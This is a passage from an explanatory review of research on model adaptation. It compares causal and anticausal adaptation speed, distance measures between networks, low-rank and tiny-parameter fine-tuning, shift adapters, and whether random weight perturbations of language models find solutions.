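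They also tested a change to P(Y|X) for just one value of X. Parameter counting predicts a large advantage for the causal model, which has to update K logits, while the anticausal model has to update K² + K. But the squared distances can be similar, and the causal model showed no significant advantage in the experiments. This is good evidence that distance predicts adaptation speed better than the number of parameters that have to change.

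### Limits of the distance argument

Even in these small models, distance doesn't fully determine speed. Suppose that the probability of rain stays at 0.5 and the promotion gives 90% of passers-by an open umbrella regardless of the weather. With the same exact gradients and learning rate as before, the results are:

| Change | Model | Starting excess loss (nats) | Squared distance | Steps to below 0.01 nats |
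|---|---|---|---|---|
| More rain | Causal | 0.368 | 2.41 | 5 |
| More rain | Anticausal | 0.368 | 5.98 | 20 |
| Umbrella promotion | Causal | 0.879 | 9.66 | 12 |
| Umbrella promotion | Anticausal | 0.879 | 7.24 | 21 |

After the promotion, the anticausal model is closer to its minimum but takes longer to reach the target. It learns faster at first, and after three steps its excess loss is 0.10 nats, compared with 0.21 for the causal model, but from the eighth step its excess loss is higher. Only 10% of passers-by now have a closed umbrella, so the probability of rain given a closed umbrella has little effect on the average loss and gets a small gradient. As in the two-weight trough, the last part of the excess loss lies along a direction of low curvature.

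This doesn't contradict the bound, which is an upper limit on the loss and can be very loose. In the rain example, with the best choice of c, it guarantees an excess loss of at most 0.1 nats after 966 steps for the causal model and 2,391 for the anticausal one. For the first 71 steps, the causal model's limit is higher than its starting loss. Le Priol and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds describe the worst case and may be loose, and they rely on their experiments to show that distance and speed are correlated in practice.

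The result also depends on how a model represents its probabilities. For normally distributed variables, Le Priol and colleagues proved that after a change to the cause, the causal model is at least as close as the anticausal one in one set of coordinates. The guarantee does not hold in the coordinates they used for training, although the causal model was usually closer there too. With 10-dimensional variables, the causal model adapted slightly faster after changes to the cause, and the two learning curves overlapped after changes to the effect.

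*Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (Li, Hestness and colleagues, 2022) gives a case where the causal model adapts more slowly even though only the cause has changed. The simple table for P(X) was replaced with a mixture of 200 hidden components, which made P(X) harder to relearn than both parts of the anticausal model. A model with the right causal direction therefore adapts quickly only if the part that changes is also easy to train.

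*Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to three variables by adding a sensitive attribute, such as gender, that influences both the cause and the effect. The causal model again had an advantage of at least a factor of K in squared distance when the cause changed, and the anticausal model usually adapted faster when the effect changed. Changing only the sensitive attribute affected both models equally. Some of the starting distributions were based on image and census data, but the models that adapted were still tables of logits.

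The proof doesn't apply to deep networks because their loss isn't convex in the weights, so the downhill direction can point away from the nearest solution. Straight-line distance is also a poor measure in some networks. Neither these small models nor the two-weight trough shows how large the difference in speed is in a network with billions of weights.

### Tests with neural networks

Bengio and colleagues included small neural networks in their original experiments. In one experiment, a network with a single hidden layer predicted each variable, and 50 to 100 rounds of adaptation were enough to identify the correct causal direction. These tests also changed only the cause.

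Scherrer and colleagues trained models on artificial systems of 10 or 20 variables, using a separate small network with 64 hidden units to predict each variable. All the models used the same set of networks but gave them different inputs. In the "monolithic" models, each network received all the other variables. In the "structured" models, it received only those directly connected in the causal graph to the variable it predicted, and in the causal models, only that variable's direct causes. The researchers then set one variable at random, which cut it off from its causes, and fine-tuned the models on a small number of new samples.

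The structured models adapted considerably faster than the monolithic ones, but the causal models were only slightly faster than the other structured models. Most of the benefit therefore came from restricting the inputs to nearby variables, and the correct causal direction added a little more. As expected, fine-tuning a monolithic model heavily changed most of its networks, including those for variables whose mechanisms had not changed, while fine-tuning a causal model mostly changed the affected variable's network.

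This is weaker evidence about speed than the two-variable experiments, because the models did not all start with equal losses. With 1,000 training samples, the amount used in the adaptation tests, the models' average losses before adaptation were similar in the setting that Scherrer and colleagues examined in detail, but their losses on individual variables differed widely. Models that predicted causes from their effects could do very badly on the causes of the variable that had been set at random, because that variable no longer carried any information about them. The causal models stayed accurate on those causes. Some of their advantage on these variables therefore came from robustness they already had before fine-tuning.

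### Measuring loss instead of speed

Li and colleagues argue that finding the causal direction doesn't require adaptation. They measure how much the loss of each conditional part of the trained model, P(Y|X) and P(X|Y), rises on the new data. If X is the cause and only its distribution has changed, P(Y|X) is still correct, so they expect its loss to rise less. They therefore take the direction with the smaller rise to be the causal one. They could not use the loss of the whole model for this, because it is the same in both directions.

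With 10 categories, their method identified the correct direction in all 100 runs after 3 iterations, while the method of Bengio and colleagues needed 33. It was also correct in all 1,000 runs on real data about altitude and temperature, where altitude is the cause. Because it ignores P(X), it still worked in the case with 200 hidden components, where adaptation speed gave the wrong answer.

Li and colleagues derive a bias in the shortcut. A conditional part's loss can rise or fall because the new data are more or less predictable, even if the stored probabilities are still correct. In their two-category example, a change that makes the cause more predictable produces a score of −0.086, which favours the wrong direction. Their method can also miss a difference in adaptation speed. In the rain example, the anticausal model takes four times as many steps to adapt, but the score is zero because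 neither conditional part's loss changes.

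## How can distance to a solution be measured?

The bound for the causal models uses straight-line distance. Le Priol and colleagues had to centre the logits first, by subtracting their mean, because different logits can represent the same probabilities. Neural networks have far more ways to represent the same function, and no single subtraction removes this redundancy. Researchers have therefore tried comparing outputs, measuring the path that training takes, and counting how much has to change. These measures can rank models differently by how near they are to a solution.

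### Straight-line distance between weights

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights and adds up the results. It outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the next layer multiplies this output by the unit's outgoing weights. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 makes its output ten times as large. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels this exactly, so the network computes the same function with different weights.

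Take a network with a single unit, with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v, so that for a positive input x it returns wvx. Suppose the shifted task is to double the input and every example has x = 1. The loss is then ½(wv − 2)², and any pair of weights with wv = 2 is a perfect solution. Here are two networks that both return their input unchanged, trained with the same learning rate of 0.01 as in the two-weight trough:

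| Starting weights (w, v) | Starting loss | Distance to the nearest perfect solution | Steps to a loss of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.59 | 73 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1 |

The two starting points compute the same function but are 9 apart, and a move of 0.1 from the second is enough to double its output. So the straight-line distance between two networks is a poor measure of how differently they behave. It can still help predict how fast they adapt. The network with the shorter distance to the solution adapts faster here, because gradient descent also depends on how the weights represent the function.

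Reordering hidden units causes a similar problem. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A layer of 100 units has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ orderings, so every solution has at least that many copies, many of them far apart. The distance to a solution means the distance to the nearest one, but nobody can search all the copies. Researchers instead measure the distance to whichever solution a training run found, which may not be the nearest.

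### Distance between outputs

Achille, Mbeng and Soatto (2018), in *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*, object to weight distances for this reason, that very different weights can represent exactly the same output probabilities. The obvious remedy is to compare the probabilities themselves. The standard comparison is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log (p(y) / q(y)),

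which is the extra loss from predicting with q when the answers really follow p. It is zero only if p and q are the same.

KL divergence has a drawback here. If p is the correct distribution for the shifted task and q is the model's prediction, then KL(p‖q) is the model's excess loss. The causal model's starting excess loss of 0.368 nats after the change to more rain is exactly this divergence. Under this measure, no model can be near the correct distribution without also having low loss. (Swapping p and q gives 0.511 nats, so KL divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense either.)

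The Fisher metric avoids this by using KL divergence only for very small changes and adding them up along a path. Gao and Chaudhari (2020), in *An Information-Geometric Distance on the Space of Tasks*, define the length ds of a tiny step in the weights by

ds² = 2 KL(before‖after) = Σ gᵢⱼ dwᵢ dwⱼ,

where dwᵢ is the change in weight i. The number gᵢⱼ is the average of (∂ log p / ∂wᵢ)(∂ log p / ∂wⱼ) over inputs and the model's own answers. A direction that barely affects the outputs adds almost nothing to the length, however far the weights move along it. The length of the shortest path between two models is the Fisher–Rao distance.

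For a single yes-or-no answer, moving the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 has a length of 0.93, and moving it from 0.9 to 0.99 has a length of 0.44, although the second move needs a slightly larger change in log-odds. A model's distance from the right answer is also never more than π ≈ 3.14, however confident it is in the wrong one, while its loss can grow without limit.

Distance and loss can therefore rank models differently. Suppose one model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.0001 on one question and 1 on another, while a second model gives it 0.1 on both. The first model's average loss is 4.6 nats and the second's is 2.3. But the first model's average distance to certainty is 1.56 and the second's is 2.50, if the answer to each question can change independently. A model with a few confident mistakes can therefore have a high loss and still be fairly near a solution by this measure.

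Output distances remove the symmetries of weight space. *A picture of the space of typical learnable tasks* (2022) makes the same point about a related measure, the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero for models with identical predictions, however they work internally. But output distances also remove information about how many steps a network needs to reach a solution. If the one-unit network's output carries normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, both starting points are at a Fisher–Rao distance of exactly 1 from the function that doubles its input, although one starting point needs 73 steps to reach it and the other needs 1.

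### Length of the path

Gao and Chaudhari use the Fisher metric to measure the distance between two tasks by tracking a network as it is trained to move from one to the other. They start with a classifier trained on the first task, match that task's images with images from the second, and create intermediate tasks by blending the matched images and their labels. They train the classifier on each intermediate task in turn. After every small update, they compute √(2 KL) between the classifier's old and new predictions, and they add up these values to get the length of the path. They then use these lengths to improve the matching and repeat the process, looking for the shortest path.

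The distance depends on direction. The paper notes that going from ImageNet, a large and varied image collection, to the much smaller CIFAR-10 is easier than the reverse. Because the distance depends only on predictions, it can also be used to compare networks with different architectures. The paper reports a strong correlation between this distance and the difficulty of fine-tuning across several image datasets. But measuring the distance requires training the network along a path to the new task, so it saves no training, and that path may not be the shortest.

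A short distance doesn't guarantee that training will get there. Achille and colleagues model stochastic gradient descent as movement downhill with random jolts, and write the probability of getting from weights w₀ to weights w₁ in a given time as a product of two factors:

probability = exp(−[U(w₁) − U(w₀)] / 2D) × (total likelihood of the paths between them).

U is the loss plus a penalty on large weights, and D is the strength of the noise in the training updates, which grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size. The first factor depends only on the two endpoints. The second, which Achille and colleagues call reachability, can be tiny even when the drop in loss is large, so fine-tuning can fail on a task that is close by other measures. The derivation assumes that this noise is equally strong in every direction. Achille and colleagues acknowledge that this is false for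 real networks, but report that their distance correlates with convergence time and ease of transfer in experiments.

### Barriers between solutions

A simpler test of whether two solutions lie in the same low-loss region is to measure the loss along the straight line between them. If a and b are the two sets of weights, the points on the line are (1 − t)a + tb for t between 0 and 1. The barrier is the amount by which the highest loss on the line exceeds the loss at the ends. The absence of a barrier suggests that the solutions lie in the same region.

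A high barrier is harder to interpret, because this test also depends on the symmetries. The one-unit network doubles its input perfectly at (1, 2) and at (10, 0.2). Halfway between them the weights are (5.5, 1.1), the network multiplies its input by 6.05, and the loss is 8.2. But the two solutions are also connected by the curve wv = 2, along which the loss stays at zero. A barrier on the straight line therefore shows that averaging two solutions' weights gives a worse network, but not that every path between them has a barrier.

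### Intrinsic dimension and low-rank updates

Another approach is to count how many numbers have to change. Chunyuan Li and colleagues introduced the intrinsic dimension for this purpose in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018), and Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied it to the fine-tuning of language models in 2020. Instead of training all the weights, one trains a short list z of d numbers and sets

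weights = starting weights + Pz,

where P is a fixed random matrix that spreads the d numbers over the whole network. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches a stated share, usually 90%, of the score from training everything.

This is a count of directions, and geometry shows how it differs from distance. In ordinary three-dimensional space, almost any straight line through the starting point will eventually hit an infinite flat wall, whether the wall is one metre away or a thousand. The intrinsic dimension of reaching the wall is 1 in both cases. If the target is a thin wire, a random line will almost certainly miss it, but a random plane will usually cross it, so the intrinsic dimension is 2 even if the wire is within arm's reach. A low intrinsic dimension thus means that solutions are plentiful in the sense of filling most directions. How far away they are is a separate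 matter. (Gan and Isola's solution density, the share of random weight changes that improve a score, does fix a distance.)

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, also restricts the change. It keeps each weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W:

W′ = W + AB.

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million weights. With rank 1, A is a single column and B a single row, so the update has 2,000 numbers, and with rank 8 it has 16,000. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, using rank 1 still means training about 3 million.

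### Mathematical reasoning with 13 trained parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of trained parameters much further with a method called TinyLoRA. The method finds the two strongest directions of each weight matrix. A few fixed random matrices recombine these directions, and training adjusts only one value for each recombination, which sets how much it contributes. Many weight matrices share the same values, so the total number of trained parameters can be as small as one.

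Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 mathematical word problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several solutions to each problem and training makes those with the correct final answer more likely. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters, and to 95% with 120. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training makes the model learn every detail of a worked solution, relevant or not, whereas a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt.

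The size of the gain on GSM8K is uncertain because the paper's main results table, which takes its baseline from earlier work, lists the same untrained model at 88.2%. The gain over that baseline would be under 4 points. Harder problems give better evidence. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 trained parameters, to 53.2 with 196, and to 55.2 with all the weights trained. Thirteen parameters therefore gave about two thirds of the full gain. A 3-billion-parameter version of the model got less than a third of its full gain from 16 parameters, and Morris and colleagues found that larger models generally need fewer.

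A solution that can be reached by changing only a few numbers is not necessarily close. The three models in the two-weight trough each need to change only one weight, but one of them is ten times as far from the bottom as another. With TinyLoRA, the count of trained numbers is an even weaker guide to distance, because each of the 13 numbers alters many weight matrices at once. Morris and colleagues don't report how far the weights moved. Their training on GSM8K wasn't short either, since it made three passes through the problems with four attempts at each problem per pass, or 90,000 attempts in total.

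The result does limit how much information the update can contain. Apart from the fixed recipe, the update consists of thirteen 16-bit numbers, or 208 bits. That is too little to store even a table that assigns one of 1,000 words to each letter of the alphabet, which takes about 259 bits. The update therefore can't hold much new mathematics, and most of what the trained model uses to solve the problems must already have been in the original weights.

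### When only some layers have to change

A network can also be near a solution in some layers but not in others. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen et al., 2022) tested this by training one block of layers on the shifted task and freezing the rest. If the network then performs well on that task, there is a solution that differs from the original network only in that block.

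The best block to train depended on the shift. When the new images were blurred or otherwise corrupted, training the first block worked best. With only 1,000 corrupted images for training, it beat training the whole network by almost 3 percentage points on average. When the images stayed the same but their labels were swapped, so that class 0 became class 9 and so on, training the last layer worked best, much as in the reversed yes-or-no task. Lee and colleagues connect this with the principle behind the causal models, that a change in the world usually affects only a few mechanisms.

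They found a similar pattern with a large pretrained image network on two natural shifts. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from different hospitals, where the lighting differs, and FMoW contains satellite images from different times and regions, where the buildings do. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Layers trained | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 |
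| First (embedding) layer | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| Last three | 87.5 | 44.9 |

Training only some layers beats training all of them partly because it protects against overfitting, and Lee and colleagues expect this advantage to disappear when data is plentiful. On the corrupted images, the gap did shrink as they added data. The higher score therefore isn't itself evidence that the solution was near, because training the full network could have found the same solution. The stronger evidence is that the network could perform well without changes to the frozen layers. On Camelyon17, it scored 95.6% with every layer after the first frozen.

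### One constant vector per layer

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, asked how simple the change in a language model can be. As a language model processes text, each layer passes a list of numbers, the hidden state, to the next. Fine-tuning changes these hidden states. Gröger and colleagues split what LoRA adds into an average that is the same for every input and a remainder that varies:

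ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ).

Here ΔW is LoRA's update, z(x) is the hidden state for input x, and μ is the average hidden state. The experiments covered 18 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and 17 tasks, ranging from sorting news articles by topic to answering graduate-level exam questions. Keeping only the constant part preserved 85% of LoRA's gain in accuracy.

They then trained the constant directly. Their shift adapter is one vector per layer, which they add to the hidden state at every position of every input, with all the original weights frozen. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, that is about 43,000 trained numbers, against 9.2 million for a rank-8 LoRA. Mean accuracy over the 17 tasks and 18 models was:

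| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.620 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.718 |
| Rank-8 LoRA | 0.745 |
| Shift adapter | 0.746 |

The shift adapter and LoRA differed by no more than 0.012 on any task. The low figure for full fine-tuning is probably due to the training settings, since changing every weight allows far more freedom than LoRA does.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the original model already contains the expertise and needs only a constant push to use it. The push is the same for every input, so any difference between the answers to two questions must come from the frozen model. But the constant isn't the only way to get the gain. When they removed the constant part from LoRA in three different ways, 61%, 84% and 75% of the gain remained.

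Distance between weights is an awkward measure for the shift adapter, because the adapter leaves the existing weights unchanged. Thirteen of the 18 models have no constant terms, so in those the adapter adds a new kind of parameter. Distance can still be measured in the space of shifts, and Gröger and colleagues did so for nine simple behaviours, such as answering in French or repeating the input. A shift kept at least 90% of its gain when scaled to anywhere between 0.80 and 1.34 times its trained length, but only half at 0.61 times. A solution therefore lies some distance from the original model, and a small shift in the right direction doesn't reach it.

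They also found almost no barriers between shifts. They trained each behaviour several times with different random seeds and tested points on the straight lines between the resulting shifts. The worst point on each line kept a median of 99% of the gain. All the shifts act on the same frozen network, so the reordering of hidden units can't create barriers the way it can between separately trained networks.

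### Rules the original model could not know

Two of the nine behaviours follow arbitrary rules that the model could not have learned in pretraining. In the cipher, the model must replace the first letter of the input according to a fixed substitution. In the lookup task, it must answer with the word that a made-up table assigns to that letter. The constant part of LoRA kept 84% of the gain on the cipher and 64% on the lookup task, its worst result on any behaviour or task. That fits the idea that a constant change can only bring out what is already in the model.

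But a shift adapter trained directly on these rules learned both about as well as LoRA did, so a constant shift can also store new facts. When Gröger and colleagues gave it larger tables to learn, it answered 99 of 100 entries correctly, about 205 of 250, and 115 of 500. A rank-1 LoRA got 95% of the 500-entry table right. A shift adapter's success therefore doesn't prove that the model already had the knowledge, at least when the task is small enough to memorise.

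Testing on new cases can show whether a model has only memorised answers. After training on eight examples of the lookup task, a shift adapter answered 28% of test questions whose letter it had seen and 0.1% of those whose letter it hadn't. For rules that the original model could already follow, such as returning the last word of the input, eight examples gave 68% of the gain from 80 examples, all measured on new inputs. The 17 main tasks also use new test questions, so memorised answers can't account for their results.

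The shift adapter failed to learn some rules. In one task, four models had to count the vowels in a list of made-up words and give the remainder after division by 3. With 10,000 training examples, the shift adapter scored between 0.36 and 0.40, compared with 0.33 for guessing. On two of these models, a rank-64 LoRA reached 0.55 and 0.52. Gröger and colleagues could predict such failures before adaptation by checking whether a linear classifier could read the answer from the original model's hidden states. In 24 combinations of rule and model, the shift adapter never learned a rule when the classifier couldn't read the answer.

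### New ability or answer format?

A gain can also come from learning the answer format, a problem Donoway and colleagues raised about fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their 13 parameters, that the model can already do the mathematics and only its style has to change, for example to produce longer solutions. The 12-point gap between their two baselines on GSM8K would fit this explanation if it comes from differences in prompting or marking, since these would then change the score without any training. The paper doesn't explain the gap. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. All their tests are in mathematics.

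The shift adapter's gains are very uneven, which also suggests that format plays a part. Accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.99 on DBpedia, where the model assigns articles to one of 14 topics, but only from 0.51 to 0.54 on medical entrance-exam questions. To improve on DBpedia, a model probably needs to learn the benchmark's own labels, while the exam questions require medical knowledge.

An experiment by Gröger and colleagues helps separate format from ability, although they designed it for another purpose. On four of the tasks, they put worked examples in the prompt, which shows the model the expected format without changing its weights. This raised accuracy by 0.07 on average, while LoRA raised it by 0.17. Format could therefore explain a good part of LoRA's gain, but the rest came from something else, unless the examples conveyed the format poorly.

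## Do random changes to a pretrained model's weights find solutions to new tasks?

The 13 parameters and the shift adapter came from training, which works out a useful direction step by step. Gan and Isola instead tested hundreds or thousands of copies of a pretrained language model, each with random noise added to its weights. In large models, many copies scored higher than the original, which suggests that solutions to many tasks lie close to the pretrained weights. But other researchers have since reproduced most of the practical gains without changing any weights.

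### Counting the copies that improve

Gan and Isola define a model's solution density on a task as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m], where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here θ is the list of weights, s is the score on the task and m is the margin. The noise ε contains one random number per weight, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which was 0.005 in the experiments. For example, δ(0.05) is the share of noisy copies that beat the original by at least five percentage points.

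This is a tiny change to each weight, but the changes add up across the model. In a model with D weights, the straight-line length of the noise is about σ√D, or roughly 110 for a model with 0.5 billion weights and 890 for one with 32 billion. Almost every draw is within a small fraction of one per cent of that length, so solution density measures how common solutions are in a thin shell around the model, not in the space inside it.

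However, the noise moves the model by only about 0.005 along any single direction chosen in advance. If a task required a move of 0.1 along one particular direction, the noise would have to be 20 standard deviations from the mean, which in practice never happens. Random noise can only work if solutions lie in a good share of directions, so a high density of solutions is closer in meaning to a low intrinsic dimension than to a short distance.

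Gan and Isola measured density in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that it rose steadily with model size at every margin they tried. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of copies that scored at least as well as the original rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K word problems and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target.

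A share near 50% would not be remarkable in itself. For small noise, the change in a task's loss is approximately

σ|g|z + ½σ²(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_D),

where |g| is the steepness of the slope, z is a standard normal random number and the c's are the curvatures. The first term lowers the loss half the time. The second raises it if the curvatures add up to a positive number, but it shrinks faster than the first as σ falls. With small enough noise, then, about half of all random changes help at almost any point that isn't already a minimum for the task. Shares of 60% or more suggest that the original sits at a low point in accuracy, with higher ground in most directions, and Gan and Isola describe the larger models this way. (Copies that merely tie with the original also count, which inflates the share somewhat.)

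The density depends strongly on the radius, as the smallest model's result shows. None of its noisy copies matched the original on GSM8K, but when Gan and Isola used less noise, they found copies whose combined answers raised accuracy from 39.9% to 54.1%. Density is also measured by improvement over each model's own score. An improved copy of a weak model can still be worse than an unmodified strong one, so the trend with size doesn't show how close the models are to any fixed level of performance.

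### Specialists and the flat average

The noisy copies could be better all round, or each could be better at some tasks and worse at others. To find out which, Gan and Isola ranked 500 copies of each model on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story ordering and chemistry. They then computed

discordance = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings on two tasks).

A discordance of 0 means the same copies are best at everything, and a discordance of 1 means a copy's rank on one task gives no information about its rank on another. Discordance rose with model size, and Gan and Isola conclude that most of the improved copies are specialists, which improve on one task and get worse on others. The measure supports a slightly weaker claim, because unrelated rankings can also come from measurement error. The scores of larger models' copies were closer together, so error could distort their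 rankings more.

Specialists would help explain how a model can sit at a minimum of its pretraining loss and still have better weights nearby for many tasks. Pretraining minimises an average over a huge variety of text. Suppose that only two tasks make up the average, and that for a weight a between −0.1 and 0.1 their losses are

L₁ = 1 + 10a + ½a² and L₂ = 1 − 10a + ½a².

The average is 1 + ½a², because the steep terms cancel, however steep they are. Moving a from 0 to −0.1 cuts L₁ from 1 to 0.005 and raises L₂ from 1 to 2.005, but raises the average by only 0.005. Someone who measured only the average would find a nearly flat minimum at a = 0, although the model there has a high loss on both tasks and each task has a solution 0.1 away, in opposite directions.

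Gan and Isola use this idea to reconcile their results with the common finding that training ends in flat regions. They also suggest that ordinary pretraining finds, as a side effect, the kind of starting point that MAML explicitly trains for.

### Three small networks that continue a curve

A small experiment suggests what may produce these neighbourhoods. Gan and Isola used networks to predict the next value of a curve from its most recent values, then fed the predictions back in to continue the curve. They compared a network with random weights, one trained on a mixture of curves (straight lines, sine waves, square waves, sawtooth waves and others) and one trained only on straight lines. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each network and looked for copies that continued a straight line correctly.

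| Training | Starting loss on a straight line | Distance to a solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | High | Large |
| Mixed curves | High | Small |
| Straight lines only | Close to zero | Zero |

Noise hardly changed the output of the network with random weights, and stronger noise changed it but did not produce a good continuation. The network trained only on lines already continued the line correctly, so noise could not improve it. The network trained on mixed curves often continued the line as the wrong type of curve. Its noisy copies produced many different continuations, some of them straight. Gan and Isola chose the copies that did best on one set of curves, and those copies also did better than the original network on new curves of the same type.

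The untrained network and the one trained on mixed curves both start with a high loss, but only the second has solutions nearby, which makes it the study's clearest example that solutions can be close even when the loss is high. The shift is mild, though, because the mixed curves included plenty of straight lines. The network's difficulty was that a few values don't reveal which type of curve they belong to. The right random change to its weights makes it favour lines, but it doesn't need to learn a new type of curve.

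### Sample, select, vote

Gan and Isola turned random noise into an adaptation method, RandOpt, which has three steps:

1. Make N noisy copies of the model, usually 5,000, with σ between 0.001 and 0.003.
2. Score each copy on 200 training questions and keep the best K, usually 50.
3. Put each new question to all the copies kept, and return their most common answer.

RandOpt uses no gradients, and all the copies can run at the same time. Across seven tasks and six models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, it mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, with the same total training computation. Its largest gain was on Countdown, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 10.8% to 63.6%. It gave no improvement on GPT-2, a very small language model, and almost none on networks with random weights.

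The comparison with PPO and GRPO favours RandOpt because only RandOpt uses voting. On Countdown, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 64.8% before adaptation, 68.5% after GRPO and 85.0% with RandOpt. In a separate comparison, voting over 50 answers raised the scores of conventionally trained models to about 79%.

Much of the gain can also come from correcting the answer format. Gan and Isola compared Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's answers to 1,319 GSM8K questions before and after RandOpt, using a strict marker that rejects correct answers in the wrong format. Accuracy after RandOpt was 86.7%. Of this, 19.0 points came from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. RandOpt lost 0.7 points on questions the original had answered correctly. These figures imply that the original scored about 56% under strict marking. The study's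 main results table gives it 79.8%, probably because the marking there was more lenient, so the gain from RandOpt in that table is only about 7 points.

The 12.3 points for reasoning also include the benefit of voting, because the comparison is between the vote of 50 copies and a single answer from the original model.

### The same gains with frozen weights

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced RandOpt's gains and then tested how much of the noise was necessary. They got much of the gain on Countdown by adding noise to a single block of layers in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, and then stopped changing the weights altogether.

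A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the simplest way to choose the next token is to take the one with the highest logit. Dufour and colleagues drew one random number per token and added it to that token's logit at every step and on every question. One set of numbers might slightly favour "so" over "therefore" throughout. Each set replaces one noisy copy of the model, and the selection and voting steps are the same as in RandOpt.

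On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%. Adding noise to the weights gave 74.7% with the same number of draws and 80.7% with five times as many. This comparison probably overstates the frozen version's advantage. In a closer comparison using Gan and Isola's own code and settings, with 5,000 draws each, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better on three of the other six. The frozen version's lead on MATH-500 shrank to 72.7% against 70.0%.

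For strong models, even selection adds little. Dufour and colleagues asked the unmodified OLMo model each Countdown question 50 times, using ordinary token sampling, and took the most common answer. This scored 92.0%, compared with 91.8% for RandOpt. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for voting over samples from this model, possibly because of different sampling settings. Selection matters more for weaker models. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 24.9% with sampling and voting, 33.2% with noise in the weights and 40.4% with noise in the logits.

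A short calculation shows why the two kinds of noise behave alike. If ℓ(θ) is the list of logits, then for small σ

ℓ(θ + σε) ≈ ℓ(θ) + σJε,

where ε now has a standard deviation of 1 and J records how strongly each logit responds to each weight. To a first approximation, noise anywhere in the network becomes noise in the logits. At σ = 0.001, this formula correctly predicted 89.7% of the cases where noise in OLMo's weights changed the token with the highest logit.

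Dufour and colleagues also found that some gains involve no skill at the task. On a chemistry task with ten types of reaction, every Qwen model scored exactly 31.9% after either method, which is the score for always naming the most common type. The model with 1.5 billion parameters had started at 6.3%.

This reply weakens Gan and Isola's argument. They infer that there are experts near the pretrained weights because voting among noisy copies of the model works well. But voting among copies with identical weights works just as well, so the gains would probably appear whether or not there were experts nearby, and they are poor evidence either way. Dufour and colleagues say that useful structure may still exist near the pretrained weights.

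There are also specific reasons to think the question is still open. Dufour and colleagues did not remeasure how solution density grows with model size, a measurement that involves no voting. Gan and Isola made that measurement with σ = 0.005, where the approximation above is poor. In OLMo, the approximation predicted 47% of the changed tokens at σ = 0.004 and 25% at σ = 0.006, so noise of that size must do something more complicated than shift the logits by a simple formula. Dufour and colleagues also tested language models with at most 7 billion parameters, while Gan and Isola found the highest density at 32 billion. Finally, a fixed bias on the logits is itself a small change to the network, equivalent to adding a constant term to the last layer. It leaves the processing before that layer unchanged, but the biased model is still a neighbour of the original in a broad sense.

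Their results on image models are more direct evidence against the idea that experts lie near the pretrained weights. They added noise to the weights of DINOv3, an image network with 6.7 billion parameters, and retrained a simple classifier on the outputs of each noisy copy. If the noise had produced features better suited to unusual images, the new classifier should have been more accurate on them. Even when the copies voted, accuracy on the lowest-scoring region in a set of satellite images rose by only 1.0 point, compared with 6.2 points when they added noise to the final class scores instead.

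### One copy on fresh questions

A solution here is one setting of the weights with a low loss, so showing that one is nearby requires a single copy that does well alone. A committee of 50 copies doesn't show this, because voting can produce a good answer from copies that are individually poor. If each of 20 copies is right 20% of the time, four on average will give the correct answer, which is enough to win the vote if the wrong answers are scattered.

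The selected copy also has to do well on questions that weren't used to choose it. If every copy had a true accuracy of 68% and their mistakes were independent, scores on 200 questions would have a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and the best of 1,000 copies would typically score almost 11 points above average by luck alone. Real copies make many of the same mistakes, so the advantage from luck should be somewhat smaller. When Dufour and colleagues tested the best single copy of OLMo on Countdown, it gained 11 points on the questions used for selection and 2.4 on new ones.

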